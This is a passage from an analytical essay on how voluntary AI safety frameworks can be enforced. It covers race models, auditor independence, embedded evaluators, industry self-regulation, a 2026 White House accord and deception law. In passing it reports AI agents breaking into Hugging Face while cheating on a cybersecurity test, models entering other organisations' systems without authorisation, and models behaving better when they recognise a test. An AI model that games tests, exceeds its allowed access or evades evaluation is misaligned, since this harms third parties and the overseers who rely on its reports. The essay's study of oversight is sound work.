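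Han and colleagues study commitments directly. In their model, two developers race for a large prize. A safe developer pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and moves faster, at speed 1.5 in the main examples. The first to finish wins the prize, and they share it if they finish together. An unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. When the unsafe speed is 1.5, unsafe development gives the developers more in total if the chance of a disaster is below about 33%. Above about 78%, they choose safety without help. In between, they would collectively do better by being safe, but each has a reason to be unsafe.

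Han and colleagues then let developers pledge to each other to behave safely. A pledge takes effect only if both sides make it, and anyone who pledges and cheats can be punished by being slowed down. Developers who refuse to pledge face no penalty, but those willing to pledge also behave unsafely when they meet one who refuses. In the lower part of the middle range, the most common strategy is to pledge, behave safely and punish cheats. When the risk is low, most developers take the risk rather than pledge. Han and colleagues want this outcome because a general ban would have blocked useful work.

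The result depends on the punisher losing much less speed than the cheat. In the favourable case, a developer gives up 0.3 units of speed to take 1 unit from a cheat. When it must give up as much as it takes away, some developers pledge and then cheat. An outside institution can do the punishing instead, with similar results.

This is decent support for voluntary commitments, but only for a kind that AI companies mostly haven't made. The developers in the model sign contracts with each other that carry penalties, and everyone can see who cheated. A company that publishes its own framework has no such contract with its rivals and can amend the text. The model also leaves out harm to the public, so "collectively better" means better for the developers only. If the model counted that harm, the range in which recklessness is acceptable would shrink, perhaps to nothing.

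The model also has a hundred developers, any of whom can interact with any other. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this work, reports that the conflict is much milder when participants vary widely in how many others influence them. This probably makes little difference here, because the few frontier companies all watch each other closely.

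*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that observe and respond to each other, and each can change its speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither company controls. When the leading company gets ahead of it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh use "pacing" to mean that the companies hold back so safety knowledge can keep up.

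Whether pacing lasts depends on how dangerous a race would be. In one of the paper's illustrations, both companies race if the danger, expressed as a constant rate of disaster, is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable, and above 1 companies no longer always race. More danger favors pacing because a disaster would also destroy the profits of the company that caused it. Companies that wrongly believe the danger is small may therefore race when they shouldn't.

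In the middle range, as in the assurance game, both companies prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In an example with a rival that always races, a company with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down for a while and 0.3448 if it races immediately. Even this 1.5% difference gives the company a reason to race.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider the threat from the repeated game above, in which both companies pace until one departs from the agreement, after which both race forever. As long as the danger isn't so high that racing stops being a credible threat, this sustains pacing exactly when both companies do at least as well from pacing forever as from racing forever. But if companies can hide their internal models for a while, a company that cheats can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, pacing then lasts only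 if this delay is short enough. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay, which would make cooperation easier to sustain even if the evaluators had no power to punish.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic. In Gan's model, three developers each choose how much of their computing power to put into making models more capable. A catastrophe would hurt all three, but each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and finishing earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. In the main scenario, a developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the total danger by 8.3 percentage points on Gan's scale. The prize accounts for 7.5 of those points. Under a rule binding all three developers, a cut of only 0.25 points would justify the same delay.

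As the prize grows, developers put more of their computing power into capability research, and catastrophe becomes more likely. In this example, if the prize makes up a quarter of what the industry stands to gain, developers put in about 8% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. If it makes up half, they put in 50%, and the chance is 75%. If it makes up three quarters, they put in all they can, and the chance is 81%.

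Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, and that one developer keeping it alone would not achieve much. If one of three developers slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Developers respond to better safety work by going faster, which offsets part of the benefit. If all three raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the risk falls to 54%, or to 4% if they also follow a common rule on speed. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on audits and controls that six companies signed in September 2026, to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race.

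The direction of Gan's result is more robust than its size, and the exact percentages deserve little weight. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a scenario that another group wrote, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that developers would choose to put half their computing power into research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the gap between what a racing developer and a common rule would demand shrinks from 33 times to about 7 times.

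Gan's model differs from Fudenberg and Koh's mainly in whether companies can respond to each other. Gan's developers each choose one level of research for the whole period, so none can threaten to speed up if another cheats. Fudenberg and Koh allow that threat, which can sustain an agreement. Real companies can respond to a rival's release, but they are much less able to respond to a training run they don't know about. A pledge to slow down internal development is therefore probably closer to Gan's case, unless someone independent can monitor that development.

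Experiments with people give some support to the repeated game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took their opponent's previous choices into account, which they must do for the threat of retaliation to work. But those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. In the simple formula, both companies are equally tempted to breach, but in practice the company in second place may gain much more from a breach than the leader. Since one breach ends cooperation for both, the promise holds only if the more tempted company has reason to keep it.

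The length of the race matters too. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play a game of this kind, in a race that lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. From then on, a player who valued every round equally would have a weight on the future of 0.8. In the example above, that is well above what is needed when the temptation is 5, but slightly too low when it is 20.

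None of these models describes a whole safety framework. Most are about how fast or how recklessly to develop AI, so they apply best to promises to pause, delay a release or run slow tests, and much less to a promise to publish a report.

### What high compliance can hide

One objection to this pessimism is that organisations keep most of their promises without anyone threatening them. In the early 1990s, a group of scholars made roughly this argument about international treaties. They found that states mostly complied, that enforcement played little part in this, and that most violations came from unclear texts, a lack of resources or changes nobody could control. They recommended clearer rules, technical help and more openness instead of punishment.

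Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but thought it might show only that the treaties required very little. They compared the scholars to a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%. She counts about as few wrong notes at its concerts as at those in a rival district that has not cut its support for music, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect to break.

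The board member did not measure how difficult the promises were to keep. For treaties, Downs and colleagues call this depth, meaning how far an agreement requires a state to depart from what it would have done without it. A shallow agreement needs almost no enforcement because a state would gain almost nothing by breaking it.

They illustrated this with two countries that each start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the benefit of the treaty rises, but the temptation to cheat rises faster. A 5% cut holds if a country that cheats is punished for two rounds. Even if the punishment never ends, the deepest cut that holds is about 37%. Both countries would gain from a deeper cut, but neither could trust the other to keep to it.

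The historical evidence mostly fits. The SALT II arms treaty let the superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%, which was close to what they already planned. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. When trade agreements became more demanding in the 1990s, governments also made it much harder for a guilty country to block retaliation. The ambitious naval treaty of the 1920s had no effective enforcement, and several members broke it, including Japan, which built one cruiser 20% bigger than announced.

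Downs and colleagues admit exceptions. Several arms treaties from the end of the Cold War required large cuts but had no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues suspect that these treaties were less deep than they looked, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and would have cut its forces anyway. That may be right, but the argument is hard to refute, because nobody can observe what would have happened without a treaty. A determined critic can claim that almost any agreement states complied with was shallow. A compliance rate still means little without an estimate of the agreement's depth, but a high rate doesn't prove that the rules were easy.

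An AI company has even more control than a state over how hard its commitments are to meet, because it doesn't have to negotiate its framework with anyone. It can write a rule, check whether it is likely to comply, and revise the rule if it isn't. A perfect compliance record after several such revisions would be very weak evidence that the company would keep a commitment it found hard to meet.

### Testing both tiers

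The table applies the test for a single decision to promises from each tier. The numbers are invented, and a serious estimate would use ranges.

| Promise | Tier | Gain from breaking or missing it | Chance of detection | Loss on detection | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the results of last year's goals on time | Hard | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Run an outside test before release | Hard | 10 | 0.3 | 20 | 6 |
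| Halt training at a dangerous capability level | Hard | 100 | 0.1 | 200 | 20 |
| Finish a difficult security project by June | Optional | 4 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

The company has a reason to keep the duty to publish, because it would gain little by hiding a bad grade and everyone will notice a missing report. Duties like this are easy to keep, so a good record on them is weak evidence that the company will keep harder ones.

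Many of the gravest prohibitions also look shallow at present. No large AI company seems to have a business plan that depends on selling weapons advice to novices, so a company that refuses to do it gives up very little revenue. That isn't a reason to leave such rules out, because a rule's depth can change while its wording stays the same, as the growing temptation in the repeated game shows. A halt that costs nothing while models are far from the threshold may cost billions when one reaches it. It is therefore more useful to estimate what the rule will require when it applies, since years of easy compliance before then don't show that the company will comply.

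Cases in which a company gave something up to keep a promise are much better evidence. Anthropic's refusal to drop its contract terms on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance is stronger evidence that it will keep a prohibition than any number of reports published on time. But this is only one case, and the refusal may have pleased staff and customers enough to offset some of what the company lost.

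Missing an optional goal is not a breach, so the loss is mostly embarrassment. In the table, the company saves 4 by neglecting the security project and expects to lose 1.8, so it will finish the project only if it values better security at 2.2 or more. A goal that mainly benefits the public, such as sharing expensive safety research with competitors, will usually fail this test unless someone pays for it.

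The optional tier can hold more demanding promises than the hard tier, because a company doesn't have to be sure of keeping them. But companies can choose easy goals in this tier too, and one that meets every goal may have chosen goals it was already going to meet. A few honest misses on difficult goals would be more encouraging than a perfect score, provided the company did substantially more than it had planned before it set the goals.

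The training halt has the largest gap in the table, with a gain of 100 against an expected loss of 20. Closing that gap by raising the penalty alone would require a loss of 1,000, which may be more than any customer, court or rival could impose. Raising the chance of detection to 0.5 would close it with the existing loss of 200, but would probably require someone who can see the training run. A company that wants others to believe this promise could also reduce its gain from breaking it, for example by agreeing in advance not to sell any model it trains during a halt.

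## Enforcing a framework through staff, auditors and other companies

The staff working on a forbidden training run are the people most likely to know about it, but they can rarely stop it alone. Customers and rivals could punish the company for the breach, but they usually don't find out about it. A promise without legal backing therefore depends on information getting from the people who see a breach to someone who can punish the company for it.

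### Staff, directors and trustees

Anthropic gives much of the daily work of enforcing its policy to one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, receives reports of violations and decides what unclear rules mean. The officer can detect a breach early and respond immediately by refusing approval. But the officer works for the company, and may have approved the decision that a colleague wants to complain about.

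Anthropic's staff can report a suspected violation anonymously, and they can take it to at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. There is no such rule for complaints about the chief executive, who decides with the officer whether each risk assessment is adequate, but adding one would take only a sentence.

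Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, protect the person who made it from retaliation, and update the board every quarter, including on reports it couldn't substantiate. If it confirms a violation involving a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, and it "may" tell the public but doesn't have to. Directors could therefore know about several serious violations that the company hasn't disclosed publicly. A stricter rule would require a public account within a fixed period, for example 60 days, with sensitive details removed.

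Employees who leave a company no longer have to fear their manager, but a contract may still limit what they can say. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing their vested equity. OpenAI then abandoned the practice. Anthropic promises that its non-disparagement agreements will not stop people from raising safety concerns about the company or revealing that the agreement exists. Confidentiality is a separate obligation, so a former employee who is free to raise a concern may still be barred from publishing the internal documents that would prove it.

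Even when staff speak up, managers may not listen. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times later reported that OpenAI had ignored security concerns from its own staff months before the break-in. If that report is right, staff had noticed the danger, but no one had both the power and the will to act on it.

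Staff may also be unsure whom they can talk to. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear could do damage even if the dismissals were justified, because employees who don't know what they may tell evaluators will tell them less. A company can reduce the problem by publishing a list of what staff are always free to discuss.

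Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust sit above the company's managers. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Under the policy, they receive regular briefings and every Risk Report. Since April 2026 they have also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and they must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models already pose similar dangers, both the board and the Trust must approve the report.

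These are useful powers, but the trustees have no general veto over releases, and they cannot block a change to the policy because the board approves changes and only has to consult them. They could appoint different directors, but that is a slow way to stop a release planned for next week. They also depend heavily on the company's managers for information, so their most valuable power is probably the right to demand an outside review, which gives them a second opinion on what the managers tell them.

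Ordinary employees also provide a check, because Anthropic must show the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 of them. This would make it hard to include a claim that many people knew to be false. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance saw the unredacted version, and they now see one with minimal redactions. The company's growth and the sensitivity of some details may well justify the change, but fewer people can now check the full report for errors.

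The yearly outside review of Anthropic's procedures could catch a late report or a missed update to the board, but not a bad risk assessment. Anthropic does not promise to publish the findings, and its detailed conflict-of-interest rules cover reviewers of Risk Reports, not the firm that checks its procedures.

### What an outside reviewer needs to see

Outside evaluators used to test a model mainly just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers, gives three general reasons for more access. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors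 cover every use of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't tell whether the company trained it during a promised halt. To check, the evaluator needs records of training runs and computer use, and assurance that those records are complete. Interviews with staff help because accurate records can still omit a whole project.

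In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. Both companies have since made arrangements, but on rather different terms.

Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR on 15 October, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its existing policy lets reviewers of Risk Reports publish what they like, including about how Anthropic treated them during the review, except for confidential details such as a model's architecture or cost.

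That policy requires a full outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a Risk Report covers a model that has passed the threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the responsible officer have approved the report, so reviewers who find a serious fault can embarrass the company but can't delay the decision.

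OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each organisation access to what its assessment needs, which may include unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with researchers. An assessor with access only to selected materials may have to ask before following up an unexpected problem, which an employee can often do without asking.

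Apollo's assignment is the clearest example of how this works. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and examine four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers
- demanding tests do not bring out subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it

Apollo will publish two reports, which will also cover what it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it supports a conclusion, but can't ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

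The rule on what employees say is more worrying. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to reveal a breach. The rule is less restrictive than it first appears, because Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits the assessment. Several such refusals would give a reader good reason to be suspicious.

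METR has more freedom at OpenAI but a narrower assignment. It will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It will set its own priorities and work with checkpoints, records of what the model did and the output of OpenAI's monitors. The assignment does not cover violations in other runs.

Goodfire, whose researchers will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, is less clearly an enforcer. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may make the models safer, but Goodfire would not be an obvious place to learn that OpenAI had broken a promise.

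No evaluator has an announced assignment to check whether a company has kept each hard commitment in its safety framework. The evaluators will study risk, misalignment or particular safeguards. They may find a breach, and their main way to penalize the company would then be to publish it. But a company could pass a demanding assessment of one training run while breaking a commitment about another. The simplest addition would be for one evaluator to publish a yearly report marking every hard commitment "kept", "broken" or "could not check".

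The size of the evaluation team is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that METR's team at Anthropic has only six people, whereas large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people with full access would spend much of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's firm sells security services, so he may have an interest in more auditing, but his point about team size is hard to dispute. A small team can still deter a breach of the framework if the company doesn't know where it will look, which is a strong argument for letting evaluators choose what to examine.

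### Who chooses the reviewer, and who pays

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient with it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each industrial plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants went on to pollute less.

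AI companies mostly use the older system, in which the company chooses its own reviewers. Anthropic has set rules to limit conflicts of interest. Its reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the people doing the work and their superiors must have no close personal relationships there. Reviewers also shouldn't depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success, so the rule would allow an organisation that got 90% of its income from them.

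Accenture is the hardest case. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing arrangements in which an embedded evaluator has other significant business with the company it assesses. Accenture is big enough to survive losing the evaluation contract, but it may have much more to lose by endangering the wider partnership than by writing a mild report.

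Nonprofit evaluators avoid some of this pressure, and Anthropic has discussed pilots in which these evaluators would use their own funds. They then depend on donors, may struggle to hire enough people, and still need the company to give them access. If an evaluator publishes a harsh report, the company may not turn its four-month pilot into a permanent arrangement, even if the evaluator never took the company's money.

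Assigning evaluators at random would be difficult because so few are qualified, but setting up a common fund would not be. Each company could pay in a fixed amount, and a separate board could use the money to commission evaluations. At the very least, a company should need approval from independent directors or trustees to replace an evaluator, and should let the departing evaluator publish a final statement.

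Even evaluators with independence and access achieve little if nobody has to respond to their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A company can give findings weight without letting evaluators make the decision. It could promise that, if an evaluator objects to a release in writing, it will delay the release by two weeks, send the objection straight to the board and publish a reply. This is much weaker than a veto, so companies are more likely to accept it, but it would still prevent directors from claiming they didn't know about the objection.

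### What happened in chemicals and nuclear power

Companies can also enforce rules on each other. The American chemical industry has tried this since the late 1980s. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety that its members had to adopt. In the early years, members assessed themselves and faced no explicit penalties for falling short.

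King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, cleaned up more slowly than chemical companies that hadn't joined. They used data on the toxic releases that plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that from 1988 to 2001, plants owned by members released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants owned by nonmembers.

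Companies chose whether to join, so it is hard to be sure that the programme caused the difference. Both teams tried to correct for this, but no correction is perfect. Still, a badly performing company could join, enjoy the better reputation and change very little, which could explain the finding.

The same two economists found a more encouraging result for accidents than for pollution: membership seemed to reduce the likelihood of an accident by roughly two thirds. An accident is sudden and public and can cost the plant's owner a great deal, so members had stronger reasons of their own to follow the safety codes. Ordinary pollution caused harm gradually, and mostly to other people. If AI companies behave the same way, voluntary rules will work better against embarrassing break-ins than against risks that build up slowly inside the company.

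The trade association made outside certification compulsory in the mid-2000s, after the period these studies cover. The studies therefore show how the programme worked when members graded themselves, but not whether certification fixed it. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the effect of certification would depend heavily on who chose and paid the certifiers.

Nuclear operators built a much stronger system. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Teams that include experienced staff from other companies inspect each plant in detail roughly every two years and grade it. The institute does not publish the grades but has shared them among the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run company had to face peers who knew its grades. A poor grade could also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because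 the operators' mutual insurer took the grades into account.

Joseph Rees described the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the industry, which gave every company a reason to care how the others behaved.

Peer pressure wasn't always enough. The institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute, which knew enough to explain who was responsible, then sent the owner's directors a damning assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Plant safety improved greatly during the 1980s, but the regulator was also becoming stricter, so nobody can say exactly how much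 the institute contributed.

The table compares the conditions in both industries with those in frontier AI in early December 2026.

| Condition | Responsible Care before certification | Nuclear operators' institute | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders regularly inspect members | No | Yes, with staff from other operators | Beginning at two companies |
| Members receive comparable grades | No | Yes, shared within the industry | No |
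| A poor result costs money | Not directly | Yes, through insurance | Not directly |
| A regulator can stop operations | For breaking pollution law, not the codes | Yes | No US agency licenses models |
| One company's accident threatens the rest | Yes | Very strongly | Partly |
| Members have little reason to compete | No | Mostly, as they served separate areas | No |

Frontier AI is closer to the early chemical programme than to nuclear power. AI companies do share some of the blame for each other's accidents. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, is investigating several leading AI companies, not just OpenAI. But chemical companies also shared the blame for Bhopal, and members of their programme still polluted more than non-members, so a shared reputation is clearly not enough to enforce a framework.

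Competition may be the hardest difference to remove. A nuclear operator in one state lost nothing by teaching safer methods to an operator in another. An AI company that lets a rival's engineers inspect its training runs could lose its lead, and antitrust law may limit some kinds of cooperation. Independent evaluators could inspect the runs instead, since they don't sell competing models. If they used the same grading scale at every company, the industry would have something close to the institute's ratings without companies revealing their secrets to competitors.

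The government's role is also different. The nuclear regulator's power helped the institute because everyone knew what it was for. A threat helps enforce a promise only if breaking the promise makes the threat more likely to be carried out. American officials have strong powers over AI companies, including export controls, but nothing ties those powers to whether a company keeps its safety commitments.

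### Insurers and customers

An insurer could charge AI developers more when an evaluator finds poor controls, as the operators' mutual did with nuclear plants. *'Rogue' AI raises liability and insurance questions for developers and deployers* (Prickett, 2026) reports that insurers expect multi-million-dollar claims if people sue developers over their AI systems' wrongdoing, which gives insurers a reason to look at those controls. But an insurer cares about the claims it would have to pay, and it can cap its cover well below the cost of a catastrophe. A rich developer can also do without insurance. Insurers have no shared grade for AI safety on which to base premiums, so each would have to judge evidence that specialists still argue about.

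Large customers could write parts of a safety framework into their contracts. A bank might reserve the right to leave without penalty if a named evaluator reports that the developer has broken a hard commitment. The developer would then face a definite loss of revenue for a breach, which counts for much more in its decisions than a vague loss of reputation. The evaluator would detect breaches, so the bank wouldn't need to understand how anyone trains a model.

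However, customers are unreliable enforcers. Changing suppliers is expensive, and most victims of a biological attack would not be the developer's customers. A powerful customer can even make it expensive for a developer to keep a promise, as Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War showed.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page commitment to four layers of control. It includes many of the mechanisms described above, such as internal checks, outside auditors and board oversight. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of its wording. The accord originally had no deadlines, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on some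 at a meeting with officials on 3 December.

| Layer | Promise in the accord | Date agreed in December | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and prevent them from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | How strong the controls must be |
| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | Whether it can stop a project |
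| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Who counts as independent, and what the public learns |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | What follows if it finds a failure |

The most important words in the accord are probably "operating as intended", which define what the internal team and the outside auditor have to check. The company decides what it intends, so an auditor could truthfully approve a filter that was designed to stop half of all dangerous requests and does so. The auditor can catch broken or neglected controls, which is valuable, but has no duty to object that working controls are too weak.

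The controls must be "robust", but no one is assigned to decide whether they are. The first layer's controls are also supposed to ensure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways, which comes close to promising an outcome no developer can guarantee. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. A promise to stop a test within minutes of such a break-in would have been easier to keep and to check.

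The signatories did not agree to refrain from training or releasing anything. By the standards of a two-tier framework, the accord lists procedures but omits the prohibitions they would normally support. A company could build all four layers, learn from its auditor that a model was dangerous, and release it without breaking an explicit term, as long as the controls worked as designed and the company could claim to have dealt with the problems.

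Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it imposes no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance, creates no certification process, names no auditors and sets no detailed technical standards for audits. The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law "over time", but they don't commit to supporting a particular bill.

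The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees much of this looseness as an advantage. It argues that companies can adapt their controls as the technology changes, and that letting them choose auditors who don't need a government licence avoids the usual problems of licensing. It also thinks the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise. These are reasonable arguments for flexible technical standards but, given what happened in Gujarat, a much weaker case for letting each company pick its own auditor.

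Cato asks who would decide whether controls are robust, whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and what would happen if a new company refused to sign. It also worries that the accord puts no limits on the government's response, so the government could punish companies with little justification. This uncertainty is unfair to companies and also weakens enforcement, because a company has less reason to comply if it might be punished anyway.

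The administration has continued to follow up. In October it set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It has no stated power to penalise a company that misses the December or January dates, but it can ask all six companies about their progress in the same room, a little like the nuclear institute's meetings of chief executives.

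The new dates make the accord easier to check, but their order is odd because companies must hire an auditor a month before they need minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The White House called these "internal standards", which suggests that each company may write its own. The deadline for the board committees is the least firm, since companies only "aim" to have them meet by the end of January.

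Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be the only signatories that had named outside evaluators by early December. OpenAI presents its November agreements as meeting the accord. Mowshowitz accepts that they plausibly do, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge of employee-level access. A weak common standard can thus do harm by giving a company an easier standard to meet than its own promise.

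By February 2027, outsiders should be able to see whether the other four companies have hired auditors and whether all six boards have set up their committees. They will learn much less about the controls unless the auditors may publish their findings, which the accord does not require any company to allow.

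## When a published promise becomes legally enforceable

A company can be held legally responsible for a voluntary promise. Under deception law, officials can sue a company whose public statements mislead people. A legislature can also require a company to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes the company's own commitments legally binding.

### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general American ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the deception test it has used since 1983, it must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, and it presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety are material. It has long applied the test to privacy policies, which few customers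 read, so a company probably couldn't defend itself by arguing that nobody reads its safety framework.

If a company states that an outside evaluator tests every model before release, and then releases one untested, the FTC can compare the statement with the evaluator's records. If the company had instead written "we strive to lead the industry in safety", the FTC would have to prove that the company wasn't striving, or that reasonable people took the sentence as a factual claim. Courts usually treat such statements as puffery, meaning boasts that people aren't expected to rely on.

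A federal appeals court took a similar view of an entire ethics code in 2017. Shareholders had sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive, who had publicly promoted the code, broke it. The court called such codes "inherently aspirational" and worried that the shareholders' theory could turn all corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud. An AI company's lawyers would surely make the same argument about a safety framework. That argument would be much harder to make if the framework labelled certain sentences as hard commitments, so the two-tier format makes those commitments easier to enforce as well as shielding the optional goals from legal claims.

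Deception law is weaker against a company that changes its mind openly. A company that sincerely promised not to release a certain kind of model, and later publicly withdrew the promise, did not necessarily mislead anyone. A company that quietly stopped keeping the promise but left it on its website faces much greater legal risk.

The remedy is also slow. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, but the agency usually can't get them for a first deceptive statement. It typically gets an order forbidding further deception, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also made it harder for the FTC to make companies repay money. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. This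 sequence works tolerably well for privacy, where a company makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly, but very badly for a promise to prevent an irreversible catastrophe.

State officials can often seek penalties for the first violation. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. A court can check this kind of assurance because it describes what the company was doing at the time. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes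 After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

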